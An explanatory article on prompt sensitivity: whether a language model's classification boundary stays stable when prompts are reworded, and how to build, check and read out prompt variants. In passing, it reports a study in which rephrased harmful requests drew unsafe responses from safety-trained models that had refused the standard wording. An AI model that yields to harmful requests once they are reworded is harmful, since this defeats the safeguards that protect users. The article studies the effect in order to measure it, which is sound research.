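# Do a Language Model's Predictions Survive Rewording? Testing the Consistency of Its Decision Boundary

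## What a decision boundary is when the classifier is prompted in words

A classifier assigns each case one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Its decision boundary is the set of points in the space of possible cases where the predicted label changes. Statisticians usually build a classifier by fitting a formula to data, and the formula then determines the boundary. A large language model, a neural network that predicts text, can do the same job without this step. A user describes a case in a written prompt, asks for one of the permitted labels and takes the reply as the prediction. However, the reply may depend on how the user words the question.

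### From a prompt to a label

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The network gives each word a score, called a logit, which is 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the network again.

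Before the softmax, the program divides every score by a number τ, called the temperature. At τ = 1 the scores don't change. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 100 all four words have a probability of about 0.25. Temperature changes the chance of drawing a lower-ranked word but not the ranking itself. As τ approaches zero, the program takes the top token every time, so in principle the same prompt always produces the same text. Researchers call this setting "temperature 0", and many studies of prompted classifiers rely on it.

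The newest models do not always let developers set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting, and some values return an error. Developers also cannot switch off the models' reasoning, so a varying amount of intermediate text may come between the prompt and the label. A single reply from such a model is one random sample, so with two labels, the boundary lies where each label comes up in half of the runs.

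One can classify text by comparing the probabilities a language model gives to each label as the next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and the prediction is positive if "positive" is a more probable next token than "negative". A rule like this, which turns the model's output into a prediction, is a readout. Another readout searches the model's full written answer for a permitted label.

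### The boundary of an ordinary classifier

If a classifier predicts whether a person earns above or below $50,000 a year from age and education alone, every possible case is a point in a plane, with age on one axis and education on the other. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and predicts "above" when the sum is greater than zero. With weights invented for illustration, the sum could be 0.05 × age + 0.5 × education − 12, where education is measured on a 24-level scale with a high-school diploma at 16 and a bachelor's degree at 21. The sum equals zero along a straight line, which crosses the bachelor's level at age 30 and the level below it at age 40.

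| Education | Age 25 | Age 35 | Age 45 | Age 55 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | above | above | above | above | above |
| Bachelor's degree | below | above | above | above | above |
| Associate's degree | below | below | above | above | above |
| Some college, 1 year or more | below | below | below | above | above |
| Some college, under 1 year | below | below | below | below | above |
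| High-school diploma | below | below | below | below | below |

The boundary runs down the staircase between the two labels. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as the set of inputs at which at least two classes tie for the highest probability. Here, a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree is such an input, since the sum is zero and each label has a probability of one half. Exact ties are rare when features come in whole steps, so in practice one finds the boundary between neighbouring cases with different labels. Anyone who can list every case can therefore trace the whole boundary by collecting a prediction for each, without knowing the formula. This makes the method usable on a language model, which has no formula in age and education.

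### The same cases, put into words

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) traced boundaries this way in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. For the income question, they combined each of the 80 ages from 17 to 96 with each of 24 levels of education and asked a model about all 1,920 cases. They used a template, which is the fixed text of a prompt with slots for the facts of each case. Their template begins with an explanation that the data come from a 2018 survey of US residents, followed by one line for age and another for education. It ends with the question about the person's estimated yearly income, the two choices, and an instruction to answer in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

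In their notation, z is a row of data, such as age 42 and a bachelor's degree. The template φ turns the row into a prompt, φ(z), and the prediction is f(φ(z)). The function f covers the model, its settings and its readout, because changing any of these can change the label.

A logistic regression takes z directly as input, whereas a language model takes the text φ(z). Suppose φ₁ and φ₂ are two prompt variants, meaning templates intended to pose the same prediction task. Then f(φ₁(z)) and f(φ₂(z)) are predictions from different texts, and nothing in how the model works forces them to agree. Each variant therefore has its own boundary over the same cases. If switching from φ₁ to φ₂ moved the line in the table above by ten years, so that bachelor's graduates crossed it at 40, five of the thirty labels would flip, all of them right beside the old line.

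Liang and colleagues' definition of a decision boundary for language models helps explain why one model can have several boundaries. They define the boundary as the set of *prompts* at which two complete outputs tie as the most probable. It therefore lies in the space of all possible prompts, which does not contain the people in the survey. For a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters, they put the number of decision regions in this space at roughly 10 to the power of 169,790. Each template covers only a tiny part of the space. φ₁ turns the 1,920 cases into 1,920 prompts and φ₂ turns them into 1,920 others, so the model's boundary among prompts can divide the two sets differently. The readout also matters, because two outputs that differ by a single space are distinct under this definition, but a sensible readout assigns both the same label.

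The boundary can also be irregular. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models a set of labelled points with two numerical features, then asked for the label of every point on a 50-by-50 grid. Even where a straight line separated the classes, the language models produced fragmented regions, while classical classifiers produced smooth ones. Renaming the labels or reordering the examples changed the boundary. Those models are now old, and they could not use knowledge of the world to classify synthetic points. On the income question, Mayne and colleagues found that the predictions of Llama 3.3 70B were stable across 50 variants except in a narrow band around the boundary.

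### What counts as a rewording

Studies of "prompt sensitivity" change different things. Some reword the instruction and leave the cases alone, which in the notation means replacing φ for every z at once. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which labels tasks by their exposure to automation, includes such a check, in which a separate model wrote three new versions of the instruction, keeping the answer keys, numerical thresholds and permitted values. On 1,000 tasks, the labels produced with the new versions matched the original exposed-or-not labels 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. The new versions also reordered the sections, so they combine two kinds of variant that are better kept separate. A paraphrase changes words or sentence structure, while a template perturbation changes layout, the order of the answer options, the names of the labels or the output format.

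Other studies reword the facts of the case. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 prompts, 262 of which remained for the comparison. In one prompt, steady rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy springer spaniel in a waterproof coat. The rewrite changes the order and structure of the description but keeps the physical situation the same. This kind of change is easy to control when the case is a row from a table, because an age of 42 remains 42 whatever sentence surrounds it. When a case exists only as text, someone has to judge whether the two descriptions still describe the same case.

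Other edits change the task itself, such as raising the threshold to $60,000, asking about household income, or dropping the year of the survey. Changing the set of permitted answers also changes the task, even if the purpose is the same. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models 210 résumés and used six answer formats, including a pass-or-fail decision, a numerical score and a comparison of two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did, and comparisons depended on which résumé came first. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including the prompt and answer format. That seems right, but a conflict between a score and a pass-or-fail label is not evidence of an unstable boundary, because scoring and pass-or-fail labelling are different tasks.

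### Why stability matters

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models for racial bias in hiring, using 24,024 paired job postings for each model. Every prediction used the same prompt, which cast the model as a hiring manager and asked for a single word, "yes" or "no", but an employer will write a different prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, varied the wording in part of a similar audit and found that two paraphrases left the measured racial differences unchanged. The order of the candidates mattered more. Those at the top of the list gained 0.11 rank positions, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic difference in the study. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude, "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests". Their null result on wording concerns differences between groups, which can stay the same even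 when predictions for individual applicants change, if those changes cancel out.

Safety evaluations often use a language model as a judge to label another model's responses harmful or harmless. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge and the responses fixed and varied only the judge's instructions, using twelve versions with the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Some versions differed in procedure, for instance by having the judge assess a response claim by claim, which is close to changing the task. But versions with the same procedure and framing still differed by up to 20.1 percentage points. The measured rate for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 points across all twelve versions, so a wording that badly distorts the rate for one model may barely affect it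 for another.

A third use is explaining predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe a clinician whose model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. When the clinician asks what would have changed the prediction, the model replies that a pressure of 110 would have meant low risk. That reply is a claim about where the boundary lies, and one can test it by giving the model the revised case as a new input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) runs the same test with edited texts. If the boundary moves with the template, though, the claim may be true under the hospital's current prompt but no longer true after a software update changes the wording.

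None of this concerns accuracy. A model may call every 30-year-old a high earner under all wordings, and be perfectly stable and often wrong.

### Three questions

One can test whether the predictions change with the wording by running the same cases through several variants of the prompt and counting the labels that flip.

When a model's answer changes after rewording, the wording may not be the cause, because a model that samples its output can give two answers to the identical prompt. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that between 5% and 13% of the harmful requests that drew a safe response in their standard wording drew an unsafe one in some other form. To separate the effect of wording from variation between runs, they also ran the standard wording five times at temperature 0 on two of their five models,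 and found no new unsafe cases. The choice of cases can also create an apparent effect of wording. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, rewording at first seemed to reverse the racial contrast, with a raw difference of −0.32, but the difference shrank to −0.01 once they compared the groups on the same applications.

A real effect of wording has at least three possible explanations, and counting flipped predictions can't distinguish between them. The model may have no settled answer for the cases that flip. It may have one that some templates elicit less reliably than others. Or the question itself may be under-specified. Zhang takes the spread among judge prompts as evidence that safety benchmarks are under-specified, which leaves open whether any particular prompt gives the wrong figure.

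## Writing many versions of a prompt and checking that they ask the same thing

A label that flips between two variants of a prompt is evidence of inconsistency in the model only if the variants differ in wording but not in content. The safest order is to list what must stay fixed and what may vary, write the variants, check them, and then collect predictions. An experimenter who sees the predictions before checking the variants may be tempted to discard those that flip the label.

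### What stays fixed and what may vary

For the income question that Mayne and colleagues used, the two lists could look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Stays fixed | May vary |
|---|---|---|
| Background | a 2018 survey of US residents | the opening sentence |
| Facts of the case | the exact age and level of education | the layout of the two lines |
| Question | the person's own yearly income | question or command, synonyms, syntax |
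| Threshold | $50,000 | nothing |
| Labels | "Below $50,000" and "Above $50,000" | the order in which they appear |
| Output | JSON with the single key "answer" | the sentence that asks for it |

Polarity, the link between an answer and a conclusion, also stays fixed. If the question changes from whether a person earns more than $50,000 to whether they earn less, "yes" changes from meaning a high income to meaning a low one. The income prompt avoids this problem because its labels are the conclusions written in full.

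The right-hand column contains both paraphrases, such as a new opening sentence, and template perturbations, such as a new order of options. If every new opening comes with a new order of options, nobody can tell which change flipped a label. Combining each paraphrase with every option order and layout solves this problem. Five paraphrases, two option orders and two layouts make 20 variants.

Judging whether two wordings have the same meaning is harder. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives examples in which shared vocabulary is a poor guide. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same but have no word in common, while deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" changes one word and reverses the meaning. Many pairs fall between these extremes. "We met at the club" and "We met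 at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the context rules out a sports club. Similarly, a substitution in a prompt may be harmless for most cases but change the question for a few.

### Producing the variants

Writing variants by hand gives the most control. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models can determine the ordinary meaning of words in an insurance contract. They wrote nine versions of their question by hand, so they knew exactly how any two differed. In earlier work that they describe, Choi had a language model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios, some of which changed the wording more substantially. But handwritten sets are much smaller, and one person's versions tend to resemble each other, so it helps to have several people write them independently.

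A program can also assemble variants from a grammar of formats, as Sclar and colleagues did in 2023. They varied features such as capital letters and spacing, but not the words. An age could appear as "Age: 42", "AGE - 42" or "age = 42". Three styles of capitals, four separators and two kinds of line break would give 24 formats. Models of that period could be extremely sensitive to such choices. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites accuracy swings of up to 76 percentage points on some benchmarks. This method produces only template perturbations, but there is rarely any doubt that the variants mean the same thing.

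A third method applies one controlled linguistic operation at a time. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote whole test questions this way, including the answer options, and changed vocabulary and grammar separately. For vocabulary, they had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms and list every replacement. For grammar, a parser first identified the parts of each sentence. A program then chose among eight transformations, considering only those whose conditions the sentence met. For example, it would choose the passive only if the sentence had a subject other than "it", a direct object, and a main verb other than "have". Llama then carried out the transformation.

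Across 23 models, the synonyms lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU by an average of 7.72 percentage points, compared with 1.64 for the grammatical changes. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence. However, one of their examples suggests that some synonyms changed the question itself. In a question about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", even though Llama had instructions to preserve specialist terms. That is not the name of Maslow's theory, so a psychology student might also get the question wrong. Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU than smaller ones, which fits this explanation, since replacing a term doesn't hurt a model that never knew it. The same procedure could easily change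 the meaning of "associate's degree" in the income prompt, so it should start with a list of protected terms, and a person should read the list of replacements afterwards.

Wahle argues for recording which linguistic changes separate two texts, because a label of "paraphrase" or "not a paraphrase" doesn't show what preserved the meaning. This record also lets researchers test whether some types of change cause more flips than others. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a test of this kind on prompts for language-model judges. They sorted the differences between prompts into six recurring kinds, including the role the prompt assigns to the model, the syntax of the instruction and the description of the output. None of the six was consistently associated with higher agreement across models.

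The fourth method is to ask a language model for variants. This is quick, and the variants usually read naturally, but their quality depends on the request.

### Two instructions for o3

Mayne and colleagues used o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, to reword prompts for two experiments. In one, the prompt asked a model for a counterfactual explanation of its own answer, meaning a description of how the case would have to differ for the model to answer otherwise. The cases were houses, and the model had first been asked whether the price was above or below $1,500,000. In the other, o3 reworded the income prompt itself. The two instructions to o3 differ greatly in how detailed they are.

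| | Explanation request, 20 variants | Income prompt, 50 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and values | copy the feature names and permitted values exactly | no rule |
| Question | must concern the model's own answer, with no mention of minimal changes, distance, cost or plausibility | may change but must ask the same thing |
| Order | keep the order of instructions, but features may change places | vary the order of the choices |
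| Output | JSON with the same four keys | similar JSON, with slight changes allowed |
| Tone | formal or plain, never informal | no rule |

Mayne and colleagues banned the word "smallest" from the variants because they used a separate prompt to request the smallest change that would flip the prediction. A variant with that word would have turned one experimental condition into the other. But the instruction lets o3 reorder the features and switch between bullets and numbers while it rewords the text, which mixes paraphrase with template perturbation. It also sets no minimum difference between variants, so o3 could have satisfied it with twenty near-copies. The instruction also doesn't guarantee that o3 followed every rule.

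The short request to o3 doesn't specify what counts as "the same thing". Mayne and colleagues print six of the 50 resulting prompts. All six keep the question "What is this person's estimated yearly income?" and both labels word for word, and most of the rewording is in the opening. Three list "Above $50,000" first, whereas the original lists it second.

The new openings also change some of the content. One reads "Examine the 2018 survey respondent information that follows and assign an income category", with no mention of the United States. Another describes the survey as nationally representative, which the original does not. A third includes a request for the participant's "annual earnings" before the usual question about income. Earnings and income are usually close for a 35-year-old employee, but a retired person can have a high income from pensions and investments and no earnings. All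 six omit the original's assurance that the data are enough to reach an answer. That assurance may discourage a model from declining to answer.

These differences are small. If anything, they make the stability of Llama 3.3 70B across the 50 variants more impressive, since some variants changed more than the wording. But if the six are typical, the central question never changed, so the experiment mainly tests new introductions and reordered options. It provides little evidence about what happens when someone rewords the question itself.

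### Checks that a program can run

A program can easily catch some errors. For the income prompt, it can check that each variant contains "2018", "$50,000", a mention of the United States, both labels, and one slot each for age and education. This check would have caught the variant without a country, but not the one about earnings.

Bellibatlu and colleagues built a more systematic audit for *JudgeSense*, a set of 880 items that test whether a model used as a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings. The items cover four tasks: checking whether a statement is true, rating how coherent a summary is, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each task has five instruction templates. One pair of templates is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

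A program checks the finished prompts for four properties:

- **Label space:** both templates in a pair request the same set of answers.
- **Polarity:** no answer stands for opposite conclusions in different templates.
- **Construct:** each template uses the vocabulary of its own task, so a question about coherence does not turn into one about relevance.
- **Non-triviality:** the two templates are not near-copies.

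The polarity check exists because one template in the first version of the benchmark inverted the true-or-false question, which inflated the measured disagreement of every judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version, which also had other faults. For example, the correct candidate always came first in its pairwise tasks, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect.

A single inverted template can make a consistent judge look inconsistent. Suppose four templates ask whether a statement is correct and a fifth asks whether it is wrong. Five templates make ten pairs, and four of these include the fifth template. A judge that is right about every statement answers "yes" to one template in each of those four pairs and "no" to the other, so its raw agreement across the ten pairs is only 60%. The cause isn't clear from the total, but a breakdown by pair would show 100% agreement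 on six pairs and 0% on the four that include the fifth template.

All twenty templates in the new version pass the audit, and rewording still lowers agreement on all four tasks. But the audit checks only structure, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge. The program treats "factually correct" and "accurate" as synonyms because the people who wrote it listed them as such. A judge could apply a stricter standard to one of them, and a flip would then reflect a change in the question. Two templates can also differ in difficulty. In one pair from the relevance task, the query starts 46% of the way through the first template and 9% of the way through the second. Reading level differs by as much as 3.7 school grades within a pair.

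The benchmark's design also limits what it can show about individual templates. Each item appears under only one of the ten possible pairs, so different templates are used with different items. A template may seem less stable because its items were harder. Comparing variants requires running every case under every variant, as Mayne and colleagues did for income. With 50 variants and 1,920 cases, that takes 96,000 predictions.

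### Checks of meaning

People have to judge whether two prompts with the same structure also ask for the same judgement. This takes little work if only the instruction changes. *JudgeSense* has ten pairs of templates for each of four tasks, so 40 comparisons would cover all 880 items, but Bellibatlu and colleagues did not have independent raters assess the pairs. They disregard the unanimous approval they got from language models because those models had consulted the code that generated the templates and the tests of equivalence.

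Checking takes more work when the facts of the case change too, because every rewrite then needs its own check. Researchers can drop the rewrites that fail if they score both wordings on the same remaining cases. Excluding mainly difficult cases can still distort the result, so it helps to report which cases were dropped.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* selected its scenes using a strict procedure that would work equally well for rewrites. Five reviewers assessed every scene without seeing any model's answers. At least four had to agree that everyday knowledge was enough to answer, that no missing condition would change the comparison, and that both available actions were natural. They also had to agree on which side faced the greater physical consequence. The researchers then fixed the set before testing any model.

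Subasic and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write four variants of each grading prompt, and human annotators checked whether the variants kept the original meaning. Three language models then rated the similarity of each pair of prompts, and their average ratings ranged from 79% to 84%. Two of these models, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, were also among those tested for consistency. A model can rate two prompts as similar and still answer them differently, so these ratings can't replace an independent judgement.

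Subasic and colleagues also asked three people whether each pair of prompts required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is good, but some pairs may not be equivalent. The raters largely agreed (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.78), which suggests that the lower ratings reflect real differences between pairs. It would make sense to report results separately for the highest-rated pairs.

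One of the printed examples shows why an average may not be enough. The question in the original prompt is whether a response in a dialogue is "understandable", and the variant replaces that word with "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense explanation can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge that answers "yes" to the original and "no" to the variant may be applying both criteria correctly.

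The automatic measure of meaning did not detect this kind of difference. It uses a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then compares the directions of the two embeddings. A value of 1 means the directions are identical. The prompts had an average similarity of 0.93, well above the common threshold of 0.80. Only 38% of the distinct words in a typical pair appeared in both prompts, so their wording did differ.

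The correlation between embedding similarity and judges' agreement was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.157). If similarity measured equivalence well, judges should have agreed more on the more similar pairs. Some prompts produced almost no agreement beyond chance despite their high similarity. However, all the similarities lay between about 0.92 and 0.95, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. Embeddings may still be useful for detecting variants that are off topic, but they don't help in choosing between variants that all score above 0.9.

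Raters can also look for a case that deserves different answers under the two wordings, which is a more precise task than rating how similar the prompts are. For "income" and "earnings", one such case is a wealthy retiree, who can have a high income but no earnings. If several people search and find no such case, that is better evidence of equivalence than a high similarity rating.

### Negated questions

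Negation makes this problem much harder. Purushothama and colleagues took 138 scenarios from an earlier study of insurance disputes. In their own example, based on a real court case, a family sues a contractor insured for "landscaping" work after their daughter is injured on an in-ground trampoline he installed. The model has to say whether he is covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand "landscaping". The nine versions of the question include a plain one ("yes or no"), one with the answers reversed ("no or yes"), several that use "agree", "disagree" or "not", and two with lettered options.

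The researchers converted every answer into "covered" or "not covered" before comparing them. When they changed the question from "do you agree" that John is covered to "do you agree" that he is not covered, the share of "covered" judgements shifted by 44 percentage points for the base version of Llama 70B and by 46 for the version trained to follow instructions.

The two questions may not be equivalent, because someone who is unsure can decline to agree with either statement. Converting the answers would then count this person as "not covered" under the first question and "covered" under the second, even though their view had not changed. The original study with human participants allowed for this by offering a "can't decide" option, which the models did not have.

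This objection cannot explain the result for the instruction-trained model. Let *a* be the share of scenarios in which the model agrees that the person is covered, and *b* the share in which it agrees that the person is not covered. After conversion, the share of "covered" judgements is *a* under the first question and 1 − *b* under the second. The difference is *a* − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1. Purushothama and colleagues report that the answers to the negated version were overwhelmingly "not covered", so the share of "covered" judgements must have fallen, which gives *a* + *b* = 1.46. Two shares of the same scenarios can't add up to more than 1 unless they overlap. The model must therefore have agreed with both statements in at least 46% of the scenarios, or more than 60 of the 138, whereas an undecided person would agree with neither.

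This is a real inconsistency, and it looks like a bias towards "yes". The model probably didn't just overlook the word "not". If it had, its converted answers would have made "covered" most probable where people thought it least appropriate. Instead, the model's probability of "covered" still rose weakly with the share of people who chose it (R² = 0.26), and this relationship reversed only for other versions. The model apparently still distinguished stronger cases from weaker ones, but the point at which its answer changed had moved a long way. For the base model, a 44-point shift could mean agreeing with both statements or with neither, so the objection is stronger there.

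The version that asks "is John not covered by the insurance—yes or no?" is ambiguous, because "no" can mean "no, he isn't covered" or "no, that's wrong, he is". The researchers converted "no" to "covered", and for this version the relationship with human judgements was negative in the instruction-trained model. The model may have misread the negation, or it may have used "no" in the first sense, so a flip here does not show that its judgement of the case changed. Purushothama and colleagues point out that people also find it hard to answer the version that asks whether the model *disagrees* that John is *not* covered. That version tests whether the model can parse the sentence as much as whether its classification is stable.

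These difficult versions strongly affect the study's main result. All nine versions produced the same judgement in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Four versions accounted for 67% of the answers that went against a model's own majority: three with "disagree" or a negated statement, and one of the two with lettered options. Without those four, all versions agreed for 33% of items. Some of that increase is automatic, since five answers match more easily than nine. Still, the first figure is a misleading measure of sensitivity to ordinary rewording, because the plain version and the one with "no or yes" rarely went against the majority.

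Negated questions are still worth including as a separate test for a fixed preference for one answer. Three of the fifteen models gave the same judgement on all 138 scenarios when the question was plain. A model that always says "yes" would pass any test that uses only plain paraphrases, but it would contradict itself on every scenario once the question was negated. It is best to report the negated versions separately and to use labels such as "covered" and "not covered", which need no conversion.

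Most of the models in this study are small or old, and none had extensive training in reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues mention a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt. The 46-point shift illustrates what can go wrong with a negated question, but it is a poor estimate of how current models behave.

### Rewording changes people's answers too

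Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is worded. If a rewording changes the answers of people who understand both versions, it may have changed the question's meaning, so a similar change in a model's answer is not clearly an error.

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), Li, Papay and Klinger compared how changes to a prompt affect the answers of people and language models. They expected people to ignore some changes, such as synonyms, typing errors, capital letters and a reversed order of labels. They expected others to matter, including new label sets, added definitions, a request for an explanation, and remarks such as "Respond fast!" Five language models labelled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion, giving 100 sampled answers to each text under each prompt. For offensiveness and emotion, the researchers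 also collected ten human answers for each combination of text and prompt.

Both people and models changed their answers more when the labels or the label format changed. Typing errors and a reversed label order affected the models more than the people. However, Li and colleagues chose six of the ten prompts for each human task by how much they had changed the models' answers, including the most extreme, so the results provide little evidence of how people and models compare on a typical rewording. The tasks were also subjective, and a judgement about whether a remark is mildly or moderately offensive may change more easily than one about income.

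The findings still help to sort the variants. Reversing the order of "Above $50,000" and "Below $50,000" is a fair test of a model, because people's answers depend little on order. Replacing the labels with "high earner" and "low earner" is more doubtful, because the new names may suggest a different threshold even if the prompt mentions $50,000. Researchers can check a doubtful paraphrase by giving each version to a separate group of people and having them answer the question for a few dozen cases near the boundary. This is more informative than asking people whether the two versions look alike. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, annotators rated the grading prompts as largely equivalent, but people who used those prompts to score responses did not always give the same scores.

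## Reading the model's answer without creating false disagreement

Once the variants have passed their checks, the experimenter runs every case and turns each output into a label. If the readout mislabels the output under one variant but not another, the result looks exactly like a flip. Giving the same label to two outputs with different answers hides a flip.

A readout that is equally inaccurate under every wording can still create false disagreement. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied how storing a model's weights at lower precision affects its scores. They show that measurement error can create or reverse a measured change in a rate if the error differs between precisions, but can only shrink the change if the error is the same at both. The same algebra applies to rates measured under two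 wordings, but not to case-by-case agreement. Suppose a readout for two labels misreads a random 5% of outputs under each wording. If the model's answers never change, the expected share of "above" labels stays the same, but 9.5% of cases appear to flip because the errors fall on different cases.

### Comparing label probabilities

For the income prompt, comparing label probabilities means taking whichever of "Above" and "Below" is more likely as the next token and ignoring all other tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) points out that this method needs no parsing and gives repeatable scores.

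The model's next word may not be a label. Suppose that under one variant "Based" has a probability of 0.90, "Below" 0.02 and "Above" 0.01. The full reply would be "Based on the data, this person earns above $50,000", but the readout compares only the two labels and records "below". If another variant makes the model start with "Above", the experimenter counts a flip even though the model's answer was the same both times.

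*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the first-token readout with the written replies of six models. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed on 66.2% of opinion questions under the loosest instruction, partly because the model often refused to answer and the readout still assigned an option to many of those refusals. When the prompt contained a sample answer, "C", the readout for Llama 2 70B gave C about 85% of the time, although the written answers were more evenly spread. Relying on the readout would therefore have greatly overestimated the effect of the sample answer. These models are old, but the problem is at least as serious for a model that always reasons before answering, since its first token belongs to the reasoning.

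One remedy is prefilling, where the program writes the start of the reply so that a label naturally comes next. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports gains of over 60 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate problem with synonyms. A model can split its probability between two words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", and the readout counts only one of them. In the income task, "Over" can take probability from "Above". According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), synonyms cannot change the prediction if the probability on all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two labels. This holds when "Above" has 0.60, "Below" has 0.30 and all other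 strings have 0.10, but synonyms could change the prediction if those values were 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35.

Labels of several tokens also need a scoring rule. "Very positive" and "very negative" share their first word, so the program has to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each label, or equivalently add their logarithms. This favours short labels, so some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens, which can change which label scores highest. If "positive" has a probability of 0.30 and the two tokens of "very positive" have 0.50 each, the sums of the logarithms are −1.20 and −1.39, so "positive" scores higher. After division by length, "very positive" scores higher, with −0.69 against −1.20.

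Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested such rules on five datasets with eleven open models. For plain-text labels, the choice of rule hardly affected accuracy. Inside JSON, dividing by length lowered average accuracy from 71.3% to 68.1%. Replacing the labels with single letters simplifies scoring, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. It also lets a preference for particular letters or positions affect the prediction. Abbas and colleagues tested one small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, on the same questions with both scoring methods. Lower precision raised its accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored the text of the options and lowered it by 13.6 points when they scored letters.

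### Parsing a written answer

A program reads the JSON reply to the income prompt by finding the opening and closing braces, extracting the value and comparing it with the two permitted labels. If the braces or quotation marks are wrong, a strict program fails to find the answer, even when a person could see it at once.

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured how much the method of reading answers matters. They had eight open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories, using four wordings and three runs of each. Each reply had to be a JSON object with a category, a supporting quotation and a list of three trigger phrases. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of replies with readable JSON fell from 98.6% under the original wording to 31.2% under one paraphrase. A more forgiving search of the text found the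 same category under both wordings for 94.1% of items. Counting broken JSON as a different answer would have shown disagreement on about 68% of items.

In their printed example, the category is "Sports" both times, but under the paraphrase the model leaves out the square brackets around the trigger phrases. The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. The original and one paraphrase require the trigger phrases to be a "list". The other two paraphrases leave out that word, and Qwen's JSON broke down under those two. So the paraphrases did not specify the format equally well. The missing word can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B failed under a different pair.

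Constrained decoding prevents such failures by blocking every token that would break the format. Researchers disagree about whether it lowers accuracy. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that fits the format if the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. They attribute most apparent losses to differences between prompts. But in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by only 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, while requesting JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by at most 5.7 points in either direction. The results could conflict because the proof holds the reasoning fixed, while a constraint that applies from the first token may change it.

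Another drawback of constrained decoding in a rewording test is that it produces a label even when the model would otherwise have refused. If "Below" has a probability of 0.02 and "Above" 0.01, the program discards the other 97% and chooses between these two. A tiny shift in probability can then flip the label, and the data contain no record of the refusal.

Programs that search free text make different mistakes. A search for "above $50,000" also matches "not above $50,000". *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) asked 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and then extracted what followed. On multiple-choice tests, this understated the accuracy of Qwen3 32B by 23.8 points. Replies without an extractable answer accounted for only 0.5 of those points. The rest came from answers that the program extracted but failed to match to the right option, so a high extraction rate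 doesn't guarantee that answers are read correctly.

### Having another model interpret the reply

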